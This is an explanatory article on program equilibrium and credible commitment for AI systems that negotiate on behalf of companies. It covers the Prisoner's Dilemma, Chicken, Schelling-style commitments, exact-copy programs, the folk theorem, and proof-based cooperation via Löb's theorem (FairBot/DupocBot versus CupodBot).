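# Program equilibrium and credible commitment between AI representatives

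## Delegated games, commitments and multiple equilibria

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory. Instead of choosing an action directly, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. The programs form an equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one while the others stay fixed. The concept is part of the study of credible commitment, which is about how a party can bind itself to a course of action so convincingly that others adjust to it. Much of the early work on commitment was about wage negotiations, house sales and diplomacy. It now also applies to AI systems that bargain for people and companies, because such a system starts from written instructions that its owner may be able to show to the other side.

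The *principal* is the person or organisation whose interests are at stake. The *representative* is the AI system or program that plays the game for the principal. An *instruction* is whatever the principal tells the representative before the game. This matches usage in economics, where Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as autonomous systems that act on behalf of human principals.

Instructions can be narrow or broad. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and appoint commissions to handle the dispute. A parliament could order its commission to send the army, or tell it to make whatever demands it thinks best. The parliament might well prefer the broader instruction if it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own.

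The AI company Anthropic used broad instructions in a trial with real goods, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Its Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. The models then traded on the employees' behalf without seeking further approval, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees who had asked for hard bargaining got no measurable benefit from it once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. This may be because the models haggled in ordinary language and could not verify how firm each other's instructions were. The stakes are higher in procurement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which examines bargaining in supply chains, points out that once a firm authorises a language model to negotiate, the model's offers and acceptances directly fix the contract terms.

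A representative can fail its principal by pursuing the wrong aim or by pursuing the right one badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) therefore gives representatives and principals separate payoffs. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. By its own measure, each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. This is a failure of control, because the passengers would have got 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beach road. Even with perfect control, losses can come from the game itself. Sourbut and colleagues prove that when each representative competently pursues exactly what its principal wants, a game's only equilibrium can still leave the principals with almost none of what they stood to gain.

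### A game with one bad equilibrium

Two companies share a warehouse, and each sends an AI representative to settle next year's terms, including upkeep. Each representative can agree to pay for repairs (Cooperate) or leave them to the other side (Defect). A game consists of the players, their available actions, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Here, a payoff measures how much a company, as the principal, values an outcome, with its attitude to risk already included. The payoffs below are the ones Turocy and von Stengel (2003) use for the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Game Theory*. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the first principal, whose representative chooses the row.

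| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second representative cooperates, the first earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating, meaning that it earns more whatever the other representative does. The same holds for the second representative, so two competent representatives both defect.

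The outcome (Defect, Defect) is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strictly dominated action can never be part of a Nash equilibrium, because the player would gain by switching to the action that dominates it.

Yet both principals would rather have (Cooperate, Cooperate). A *Pareto improvement* on an outcome is another outcome that leaves every player at least as well off, and a strict one also makes at least one player better off. An outcome is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no feasible outcome is a strict Pareto improvement on it. Mutual defection is inefficient because (2, 2) improves on (1, 1). An efficient outcome need not be fair. For example, (3, 0) is also efficient, because any change that helps the second principal makes the first worse off.

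A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Here it is 1, because the worst the second representative can do to the first is defect, and the first's best reply still earns 1. No principal has reason to accept an arrangement that leaves it with less, since it could refuse and earn at least 1 whatever the other side did.

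### A game with several equilibria

The companies must also decide who gets the front loading dock. Each representative can insist on it (Dare) or give way (Swerve). If both insist, the talks collapse and the lease lapses. If both give way, they take turns. This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to turn aside loses face. The payoffs are the core of a larger example in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

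| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates the other. A representative does better to dare if the other swerves (5 rather than 3) and to swerve if the other dares (1 rather than -9). So (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare) are both Nash equilibria, and the principals rank them in opposite order. (Swerve, Swerve) is not an equilibrium, because either representative could gain 2 by daring. The minimax payoff is again 1, which a representative can secure by swerving.

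There is a third equilibrium, in which the representatives randomise. A player will only randomise between two actions that promise it the same payoff on average, since otherwise it would simply take the better one. Suppose, then, that the second representative dares with probability *p*. The first can expect

- from Dare: -9*p* + 5(1 - *p*) = 5 - 14*p*
- from Swerve: 1*p* + 3(1 - *p*) = 3 - 2*p*

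These are equal when 12*p* = 2, so *p* = 1/6, and either action then yields 3 - 2/6 = 8/3. By symmetry, the first representative must also dare with probability 1/6. The talks collapse one time in 36, both sides give way 25 times in 36, and one side gets the dock outright the other 10 times. Each principal has an expected payoff of 8/3, less than the 3 it would get from taking turns, so the mixed equilibrium is inefficient.

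In a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own, which Turocy and von Stengel call the least intuitive aspect of such equilibria. If the second principal lost 19 instead of 9 in a collapse, its representative would still dare with probability 1/6 in the new equilibrium, although one would expect it to grow more cautious. The first representative's probability of daring would fall instead, to 1/11. It is doubtful that real negotiators behave like this, which is one reason to hesitate before treating the mixed equilibrium as a forecast.

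The collapse at (Dare, Dare) is a case of *miscoordination*. Each representative plays its part in the equilibrium its own principal prefers, but the two equilibria differ. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) classes Chicken as a mixed-motive coordination problem, in which the players both want to avoid a clash but disagree about how.

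### Binding a representative in advance

Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a party to such a dispute can gain by giving up some of its own freedom. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he won't do it. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

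A bargaining agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. One use Schelling lists for an agent is that the principal can give it instructions that are difficult or impossible to change and that the other party can see. For example, a board of directors might authorise its buyer to spend up to $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for months, in which case the buyer wins the negotiation because they have no authority to offer more.

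A principal makes a *unilateral commitment* when it binds its own representative to an action, whatever anyone else does. In Chicken, if the first company visibly binds its representative to Dare, the second must choose between -9 for daring and 1 for swerving. It swerves, and the first company gets 5. This assumes that the second company has not already committed itself. If both companies bind their representatives to Dare, both get -9.

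The same kind of commitment doesn't help a company in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it binds its representative to Defect, it only commits to what everyone already expected, and it gets 1. If it binds its representative to Cooperate, the other side defects and it gets 0.

It helps there to make a *conditional commitment*, a binding promise whose content depends on what the others have committed to. Suppose the first company announces that its representative will cooperate if the second company has bound its own representative to cooperate, and will defect otherwise. The second company then gets 2 if it binds its representative to cooperate and at most 1 otherwise, so it binds its representative and both companies get 2.

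Such an announcement contains a threat and a promise, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma only the promise needs to be binding. The first representative would respond to defection by defecting anyway. Once the other side has committed to cooperate, however, the first representative could get a payoff of 3 by defecting, and the binding promise prevents this. Schelling remarks that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which lets them make promises that others will rely on.

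In Chicken, suppose the first company commits its representative to swerve if the second company has bound its own to swerve, and to dare otherwise. Both parts of this commitment must be binding. If the second company complies, the first would rather dare and get 5, and if the second binds its representative to Dare, the first would rather swerve and avoid -9. If the second company believes the commitment, it expects 3 from complying, 1 from leaving its representative free and -9 from committing to Dare, so it complies and the companies end up taking turns. But a company able to bind itself first has little selfish reason to offer these terms, since a plain commitment to Dare would earn it 5.

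Conditional commitments become awkward when both principals want to make them at once, because the content of each depends on the content of the other. Programs that read each other's code can resolve this circularity. So can *joint commitment*, in which the principals sign a single agreement about both representatives' instructions that takes effect only if everyone signs. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress the last condition in their story of the two countries. If one parliament restricted its commission whether or not the other signed, the other could profit by ordering its own commission to act aggressively.

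A joint commitment has no first mover and can produce outcomes that no single instruction could. The warehouse companies could agree to toss a coin for the dock and bind the loser's representative to swerve and the winner's to dare. Each company's expected payoff would be (5 + 1)/2 = 3, with no risk of collapse.

### Stability and selection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the principals can easily identify (Cooperate, Cooperate) as an outcome they both prefer to mutual defection. The problem is *stability*, because each representative gains by deviating from that outcome. Solving it calls for a device that removes that gain.

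Chicken already has two stable and efficient outcomes without any commitments. Once the representatives have settled on (Dare, Swerve), neither gains by changing its action alone, so the outcome needs no enforcement. But the players lack a way to arrive at the same equilibrium, a problem game theorists call *equilibrium selection*.

In some games with several equilibria, there is a plausible answer to which one to expect. Turocy and von Stengel describe two firms that each choose high-bandwidth or low-bandwidth equipment. If both choose high they get 2 each, if both choose low they get 1 each, and a firm that chooses high alone gets 0. Both matching choices are equilibria, but both firms prefer the first, which is some reason to expect it, though low bandwidth is the safe choice for a firm that doubts the other will choose high. There is no such argument in Chicken, because any reason to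 expect one company's favourite equilibrium is an equally good reason to expect the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that one might predict the mixed equilibrium because the game is symmetric, but reply that games need not be symmetric and that in many games it is unclear which equilibrium to expect.

Being able to sign a binding agreement does not remove the difficulty, because principals compare an agreement with the *default*, the way the game would be played without one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both expect (1, 1) by default, and (2, 2) is better for both. In Chicken, the coin toss is worth 3 to each company. If both expect the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 8/3 to each, they will sign. But if each expects the other to back down, each expects 5, and neither will regard the coin toss as an improvement, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe.

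The Prisoner's Dilemma also has a selection problem once commitments are available. The first company could have offered worse terms, under which its representative cooperates with probability 0.51 and otherwise defects if the second company binds its own representative to Cooperate. The second company would then expect 1.02 from complying, still more than the 1 it gets by refusing, while the first would expect 2.49. The second company could make the same offer if it moved first. A commitment device strong enough to make (2, 2) stable can also make these unequal outcomes stable, and the companies then have to settle which outcome to adopt.

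## Programs that read each other's code

Suppose each warehouse company promises that its representative will do whatever the other company's representative does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit these promises, so the promises don't determine which happens. If one company promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions fits both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses these cases to show how conditional commitments can fail to determine an outcome. The problem arises because each action depends on the other. In a program game, each action depends instead on the other side's program, whose text is fixed before anyone acts.

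### The program game

Take any base game with two players and a finite number of actions, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the players' payoffs. In the corresponding *program game*, each player submits a program without having seen the other's. Each program then receives the other program's text as input and outputs an action in the base game, or a set of probabilities for choosing between actions. Write *p*₁(*p*₂) for the output of program *p*₁ after it reads *p*₂. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1 gets

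*u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁))

and player 2 gets the same expression with *u*₂ in place of *u*₁. The pair is a *program equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

Each principal's only choice is which program to submit. The program is a commitment because it then runs as written, even when this hurts the principal who submitted it. The two programs' outputs take effect simultaneously. If one program outputs probabilities, the other may be able to compute them from the text, but it cannot determine which action the random draw produces.

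The programs receive these payoffs only if both produce an output. If each program runs the other to see what it does before choosing a reply, neither finishes, because each keeps running the other, as Howard (1988) points out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The organisers of the game can't always detect programs that won't finish, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will.

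A program game needs some restriction to deal with programs that might never finish. Howard proposes a time limit. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a programming language without loops, in which every program finishes, and assigns a very low payoff to any player who submits a faulty program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) mentions treating a program that never finishes as if it had defected. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which studies collusion between AI agents, admits only programs that finish against every other admissible program.

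### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a very simple program is enough to make cooperation stable:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both companies submit this program, the texts match, both representatives cooperate and each company gets 2. If the first company submits any other program, the texts differ and the second company's program defects. The first company then gets 1 if its own program defects, 0 if it cooperates and something in between if it randomises, so deviating earns it at most 1 instead of 2. The same is true for the second company, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

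The proof does not depend on what the deviating program does. The exact-copy program defects against any program whose text differs from its own, whether that program tries to exploit it or always cooperates. The test is crude, but it avoids circularity because comparing two texts doesn't require knowing how either program will act.

The idea took about twenty years to reach this form. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested that players could exchange descriptions of their code before a game, though he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard, in 1988, each described an algorithm that always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Howard learned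 of McAfee's result only when his own paper was about to be printed.

Howard wanted to make sense of an argument that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s. It held that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike and make the same choice, so each should cooperate. Howard replaced the assumption of shared rationality with shared code, which a player can check. He imagined a tournament in which five copies of the exact-copy program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. The payoffs are the same as in the warehouse example. Each exact-copy program earns 2 in four games and 1 in five games, for a total of 13. Each defector earns 1 in all nine games, for a total of 9. Howard also argued that any small group of invaders would do badly and die out in a population made up entirely of exact-copy programs.

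In Howard's paper the programs are contestants in a tournament, and nobody chooses them strategically. Oesterheld credits Ariel Rubinstein (in a 1998 book) and Tennenholtz with turning the idea into a game in which the players choose programs. Both also considered games beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked which payoffs such a game can sustain. Tennenholtz named the concept, specified a formal language for the programs, and allowed any number of players and randomised actions.

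### How a program can refer to itself

The exact-copy program has to compare the other program's text with its own, but it can't store a complete copy of itself, because it would have to be longer than the copy. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by building the expression "MY PROGRAM" into the language, so that the computer supplies the text. Howard shows that a program can make the comparison without this feature.

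His program consists of a set of instructions, T, followed by T again in quotation marks. The instructions tell the computer to check that the text it receives begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only T followed by "T" passes both checks. This is the program's own text, so the program can recognize an exact copy of itself even though it quotes only half of that text.

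Howard's BASIC version has 37 lines, of which 18 are instructions, 18 store the same instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program compares the stored lines first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. Programmers call the general technique *quining*. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, guarantees that it works for any computable task in which a program needs its own text.

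### The folk theorem for programs

The same construction works in other games. Tennenholtz proved that a payoff profile can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it gives every player at least their minimax payoff and the players can produce it by each choosing an action or randomising independently.

It is called a folk theorem because it resembles results about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. In those games, players can sustain cooperation by punishing a deviation in a later round. A game played only once has no later rounds, and van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) explain in *Program equilibrium* that the difficulty is to make one player's commitment depend on the other's. Programs can do this because they can read each other's code and detect a deviation before they act.

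For two players, the proof goes as follows.

1. Choose a target. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the actions, possibly randomised, that the representatives are to play, and suppose they give the players at least their minimax payoffs, *v*₁ and *v*₂.
2. Find the punishments. Let *m*₁ be the action, possibly randomised, with which player 1 can hold player 2 down to *v*₂, and let *m*₂ be the action with which player 2 can hold player 1 down to *v*₁.
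3. Write a single program that contains all four actions. If the other program is identical to it, it plays *s*₁ when it represents player 1 and *s*₂ when it represents player 2. If the other program differs in any way, it plays *m*₁ or *m*₂ instead. Both players submit the same text, and the computer tells each program whom it represents.
4. If both players submit this program, the representatives play the target.
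5. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program plays *m*₂. No reply to *m*₂ earns player 1 more than *v*₁, and player 1 was already getting at least that much, so the deviation gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

The deviating program can find *m*₂ in the other program's text and choose the best reply to it, but that reply earns only *v*₁. If *m*₂ is random, the deviating program could earn more by seeing the result of the draw before acting, so the outputs have to take effect simultaneously.

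The converse is easier to prove. The programs randomise independently, so they can only produce payoffs that independent randomisation allows. No equilibrium can give a player less than their minimax payoff. In a two-player game, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a possibly randomised action that secures this payoff on average, whatever the other does. A player who expected less could do better by submitting a program that always plays that action.

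With more than two players, the agreed program specifies a joint punishment for each possible deviator, and all the other players' programs carry it out. The construction covers only deviations by a single player.

The theorem implies that mutual swerving can be stable in Chicken. Suppose both companies submit a program that swerves against an exact copy of itself and dares against anything else. A company that submits a different program then faces Dare and gets at most 1 instead of 3. The punishment can also hurt the company that imposes it. If the deviating program dares too, both companies get -9, and the punishing program cannot back down as a human negotiator might.

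### Unequal equilibria

The theorem covers a wide range of outcomes, many of them lopsided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let the target be that the first representative always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 0.6. The payoffs are

- for the first company: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- for the second company: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4

Both companies get more than the minimax payoff of 1. If they submit the corresponding program, which defects against everything except an exact copy of itself, the first company would lose 0.2 by deviating and the second would lose 1.4. So this is a program equilibrium, although the second company gets twice as much as the first. It is also efficient, because any change that gives the first company more gives the second less.

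With these payoffs, a representative that cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own company's payoff by 1 and raises the other company's by 2. If the first representative cooperates with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, the companies get 1 + 2*b* - *a* and 1 + 2*a* - *b*. Program equilibria can sustain exactly the combinations of *a* and *b* that give both companies at least 1. This condition holds when neither representative cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

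### Commitment devices and joint lotteries

Kalai and colleagues replace programs with *commitment devices*, a broader category that includes anything selecting a player's action in response to the other player's device. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards tough ones. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma and the lawyers know each other's types, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers.

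To avoid circular conditions, Kalai and colleagues require a device to respond to the other device, not to the action that device selects. In their example, two shops both advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible. If each shop instead promises to undercut the price *posted* in the other's advertisement, both sell at $450.

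The devices are also voluntary. Each player can decline to commit and choose an action in the base game as usual, and the other player's device cannot depend on which action that player chooses. In Tennenholtz's game, by contrast, every player submits a program that the others can read.

But the largest gain comes from letting the players coordinate their random choices. Kalai and colleagues use the following game, in which each player can fight for a prize or relinquish it.

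| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting guarantees a player at least 2, which is also the minimax payoff. The players would do much better if they tossed a coin for the prize and the loser relinquished it, since each would then average 5. Programs that randomise independently cannot achieve this. If each fights with probability *q*, each player's expected payoff is 2*q*² + 10*q*(1 - *q*), which peaks at only 3.125 when *q* = 5/8. At that probability, both players fight or both relinquish more than half the time.

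The coin toss requires a *correlated* outcome, in which the players' actions depend on the same random event. Kalai and colleagues show that their devices can produce one without a third party to toss the coin. Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome from the lottery. Otherwise, each player takes its fallback action.

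For example, suppose that under the agreed lottery the first player gets the prize if the remainder is at most 0.5, and the second gets it otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the remainder is 0.3 and the first player gets the prize. Neither player can rig the draw if the other picks its number uniformly at random, because every remainder is then equally likely. A player also can't gain by naming a different lottery, because the other player's fallback action is to fight, which leaves the deviator with at most 2 instead of 5. The loser of the draw would rather fight and get 2 than accept 0, so the devices must bind both players before the draw.

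In games where the punishment is random, each player draws a fallback action at random before submitting, and the other player's device does not react to the draw. This gives the *commitment folk theorem*: every finite two-player game has a single set of voluntary devices whose equilibria include every payoff profile that a lottery over outcomes can produce and that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs.

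Programs are not inherently weaker than these devices. As Kalai and colleagues note, Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which players don't choose their programs at random. If each player wrote a random number into its program, and the programs ignored these numbers when comparing texts, the programs could use the numbers to run the same joint lottery.

This extension adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the warehouse payoffs, because independent randomisation can already produce every average payoff that a lottery can.

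### The brittleness of exact matching

Howard noticed a weakness in his own program. Anyone can insert a few extra spaces in one of its lines, change the stored copy to match, and obtain another program that recognises itself. The two versions differ in no way that matters, but each fails to recognise the other and defects. The same thing happens if the companies use different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques", and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle".

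In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stray space lowers each company's payoff by 1, because both defect instead of cooperating. The loss can be far larger in other games. Suppose both warehouse companies intend to take turns at the loading dock, and each submits a program that swerves against an exact copy and dares against anything else. If the texts differ by one space, each program treats the other as a deviator and dares. Each company then gets -9, which is worse than anything it could have expected from giving way.

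Howard suggests a slightly looser test, in which a program looks only at the subroutine that the other program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. He raises this partly to answer the objection that two identical programs are a single player, since programs that share only this subroutine could differ in everything else. He also notes that one could write two different programs that each recognise the other. A program could also carry a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would have to work out beforehand which programs deserve to be on it. In all these cases, the principals still need to know the relevant code character by character.

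A more natural test would compare the programs' behavior instead of their text, but van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs. Less ambitious tests are possible, and some programs with different code can cooperate by proving facts about each other or by running each other. Oesterheld examines four such programs and finds that they can all cooperate with one another, but that the exact-copy program defects against each of them and they defect against it.

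Even where matching works, the principals may not use it. Mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, because if both companies submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by changing its own program while the other still defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises can also be reached as a program equilibrium, with each player submitting a program that plays its part unconditionally. These programs ignore what they read, so a player who deviates can change only its own action, and in a Nash equilibrium that brings no gain.

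If the companies could choose only between always defecting and the exact-copy program, there would be a good argument for the exact-copy program. It earns 2 instead of 1 if the other company also submits it, and the same 1 if the other company submits the defector. The argument is weaker in the full program game, because there are countless versions of the exact-copy program and a company that picks one at random will almost certainly fail to match the other's. The companies can solve this by talking first and agreeing on a file. Kalai and colleagues observe that contracts are much the same, since two parties are unlikely to sign the same contract if they cannot communicate but fairly likely to do so after some non-binding discussion.

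## Cooperation by proof and by simulation

Companies that can talk can agree on a file in advance, but then they are bound to every character of its text. A company usually cares only about what the other side's representative will do, so the natural instruction is "cooperate if the other program cooperates with this one". If both companies give this instruction, each program has to work out the other's action before choosing its own, which starts the endless regress that Howard described. Two ways to stop the regress are known. A program can search for a mathematical proof about what the other program does, or it can run the other program but, with a small probability, act without running it.

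### Searching for a proof

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", takes the first approach:

> Search for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other program cooperates with this program. If the search finds one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The proofs are written in a fixed formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Such a system can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so statements about them become statements of arithmetic. A computer can check whether a given text is a valid proof, and the simplest search goes through every text of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order. The search always ends, whatever the other program is, because DupocBot never runs that program.

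If the other program always cooperates, there is a short proof that it does, and DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates as long as *k* is large enough. No proof of any length shows that a program that always defects will cooperate, provided the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, so DupocBot defects against it. Because DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program does too, it never gets the payoff of 0 that goes to a lone cooperator. Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*.

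Much less obviously, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other once *k* is large enough. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, so a proof about the first copy would seem to need a proof about the second, which would need another proof about the first, and so on past any length limit. Both searches would then fail and both copies would defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists were asked what the two copies do without being given hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% predicted defection even after discussing it for five minutes.

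### Why two copies cooperate

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words:

> If a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Löb's theorem implies that a sound system can prove the quoted statement for a given P only when it can prove P.

Let P be the statement that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, and ignore the length limit for now. If P has a proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, so P is true. This reasoning uses only the text of the program, so the system can carry it out formally. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so both copies find it and cooperate.

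The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, much as a program can contain a description of its own text. Let Ψ be the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, the two copies cooperate." The argument that follows is slightly more detailed than the outline Critch and colleagues give.

1. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that the proof exists. Ψ states that if such a proof exists, the copies cooperate. Combining the two gives a proof that the copies cooperate.
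2. If there is a proof that the copies cooperate, their searches find it and they do cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if there is a proof of Ψ, the copies cooperate. But this is exactly what Ψ states, so they amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. There is therefore a proof of Ψ, and by step 3 the copies cooperate.

The argument only ever needs a proof and a proof that this proof exists, not an infinite tower of them.

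Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues published it in 2014, calling the program FairBot, and showed that the two programs don't have to be copies. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. So a proof of "A and B" would make both statements true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This argument doesn't depend on how the programs are worded, so a stray space, which would make two exact-copy programs defect against each other, does no harm. The programs can be in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different formal systems if those systems share a core strong enough for the argument.

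Two DupocBots are also a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one company switches to a program that might defect, there is no proof that it cooperates, so the other company's DupocBot defects. The company that switched then gets at most 1 instead of 2.

### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues mostly studied idealised programs that search through all proofs, however long. No real program can do this, because no procedure can tell for every statement whether a proof exists. Limiting the length of the proofs makes the search possible, but the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees must then fit within the limit.

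Critch proved a version of the theorem that deals with this. The proof has to mention the number *k*, but writing *k* down takes only about log *k* characters. A limit of a trillion characters, for example, can be written in 13 digits. The required proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and beyond some threshold it fits. The theorem shows that this threshold exists but not how large it is.

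The result covers many pairs of programs besides copies of DupocBot. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a proof, within its length limit, that the other cooperates with it, and the limit must be higher for opponents with longer source code. Companies can therefore write their own versions without seeing each other's in advance.

DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify within the limit that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too complicated for the search. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards people for writing programs that others can check. They also show that the approach tolerates some randomness. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. Both then cooperate at the same time in at least 2*q* - 1 of cases, which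 is 90% when *q* is 0.95.

### DupocBot and its mirror image

CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", reverses the rule. It searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program defects against it. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise it cooperates. It is the friendlier program in one respect, because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. It defects only when it has a proof that the other program does too.

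Yet two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when *k* is large. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. When two copies of either program meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent, and the outcome is the one the programs try to prove.

Critch and colleagues recommend that an institution adopt something like DupocBot's rule before it reveals its inner workings. An institution's bylaws and procedures are a kind of program that outsiders can inspect. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither has learned enough about the other to predict defection, so revealing their inner workings to each other could lead both to defect.

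They also conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs look the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which suggests that they take opposite actions, but the swap does not extend to the proof system. If the system represents one action as 0 and the other as 1, for instance, a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection.

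In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system in which the exchange works exactly. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They also name programs so that exchanging the two symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. Exchanging the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

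1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Exchanging the actions turns the first statement into the second.
2. The two searches have the same length limit, so either both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false. This is impossible in a sound system.
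4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, since these are their default actions.

This holds for every *k*. The table gives the warehouse companies' payoffs for this and the other pairings when *k* is large, with the row company's payoff first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
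| **CupodBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot cannot prove this within its limit. CupodBot cooperates because a search has failed, and proving that a search fails can take more characters than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, and cooperates if it finds one. Finding the proof would make the statement false, so the program finds none and defects. The statement is therefore true but has no proof within the limit. A partner that cooperates unless it finds a reason not to may thus fail DupocBot's test.

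Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Their formalisation is about 159,000 lines long and took around two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and language models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to check for themselves that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

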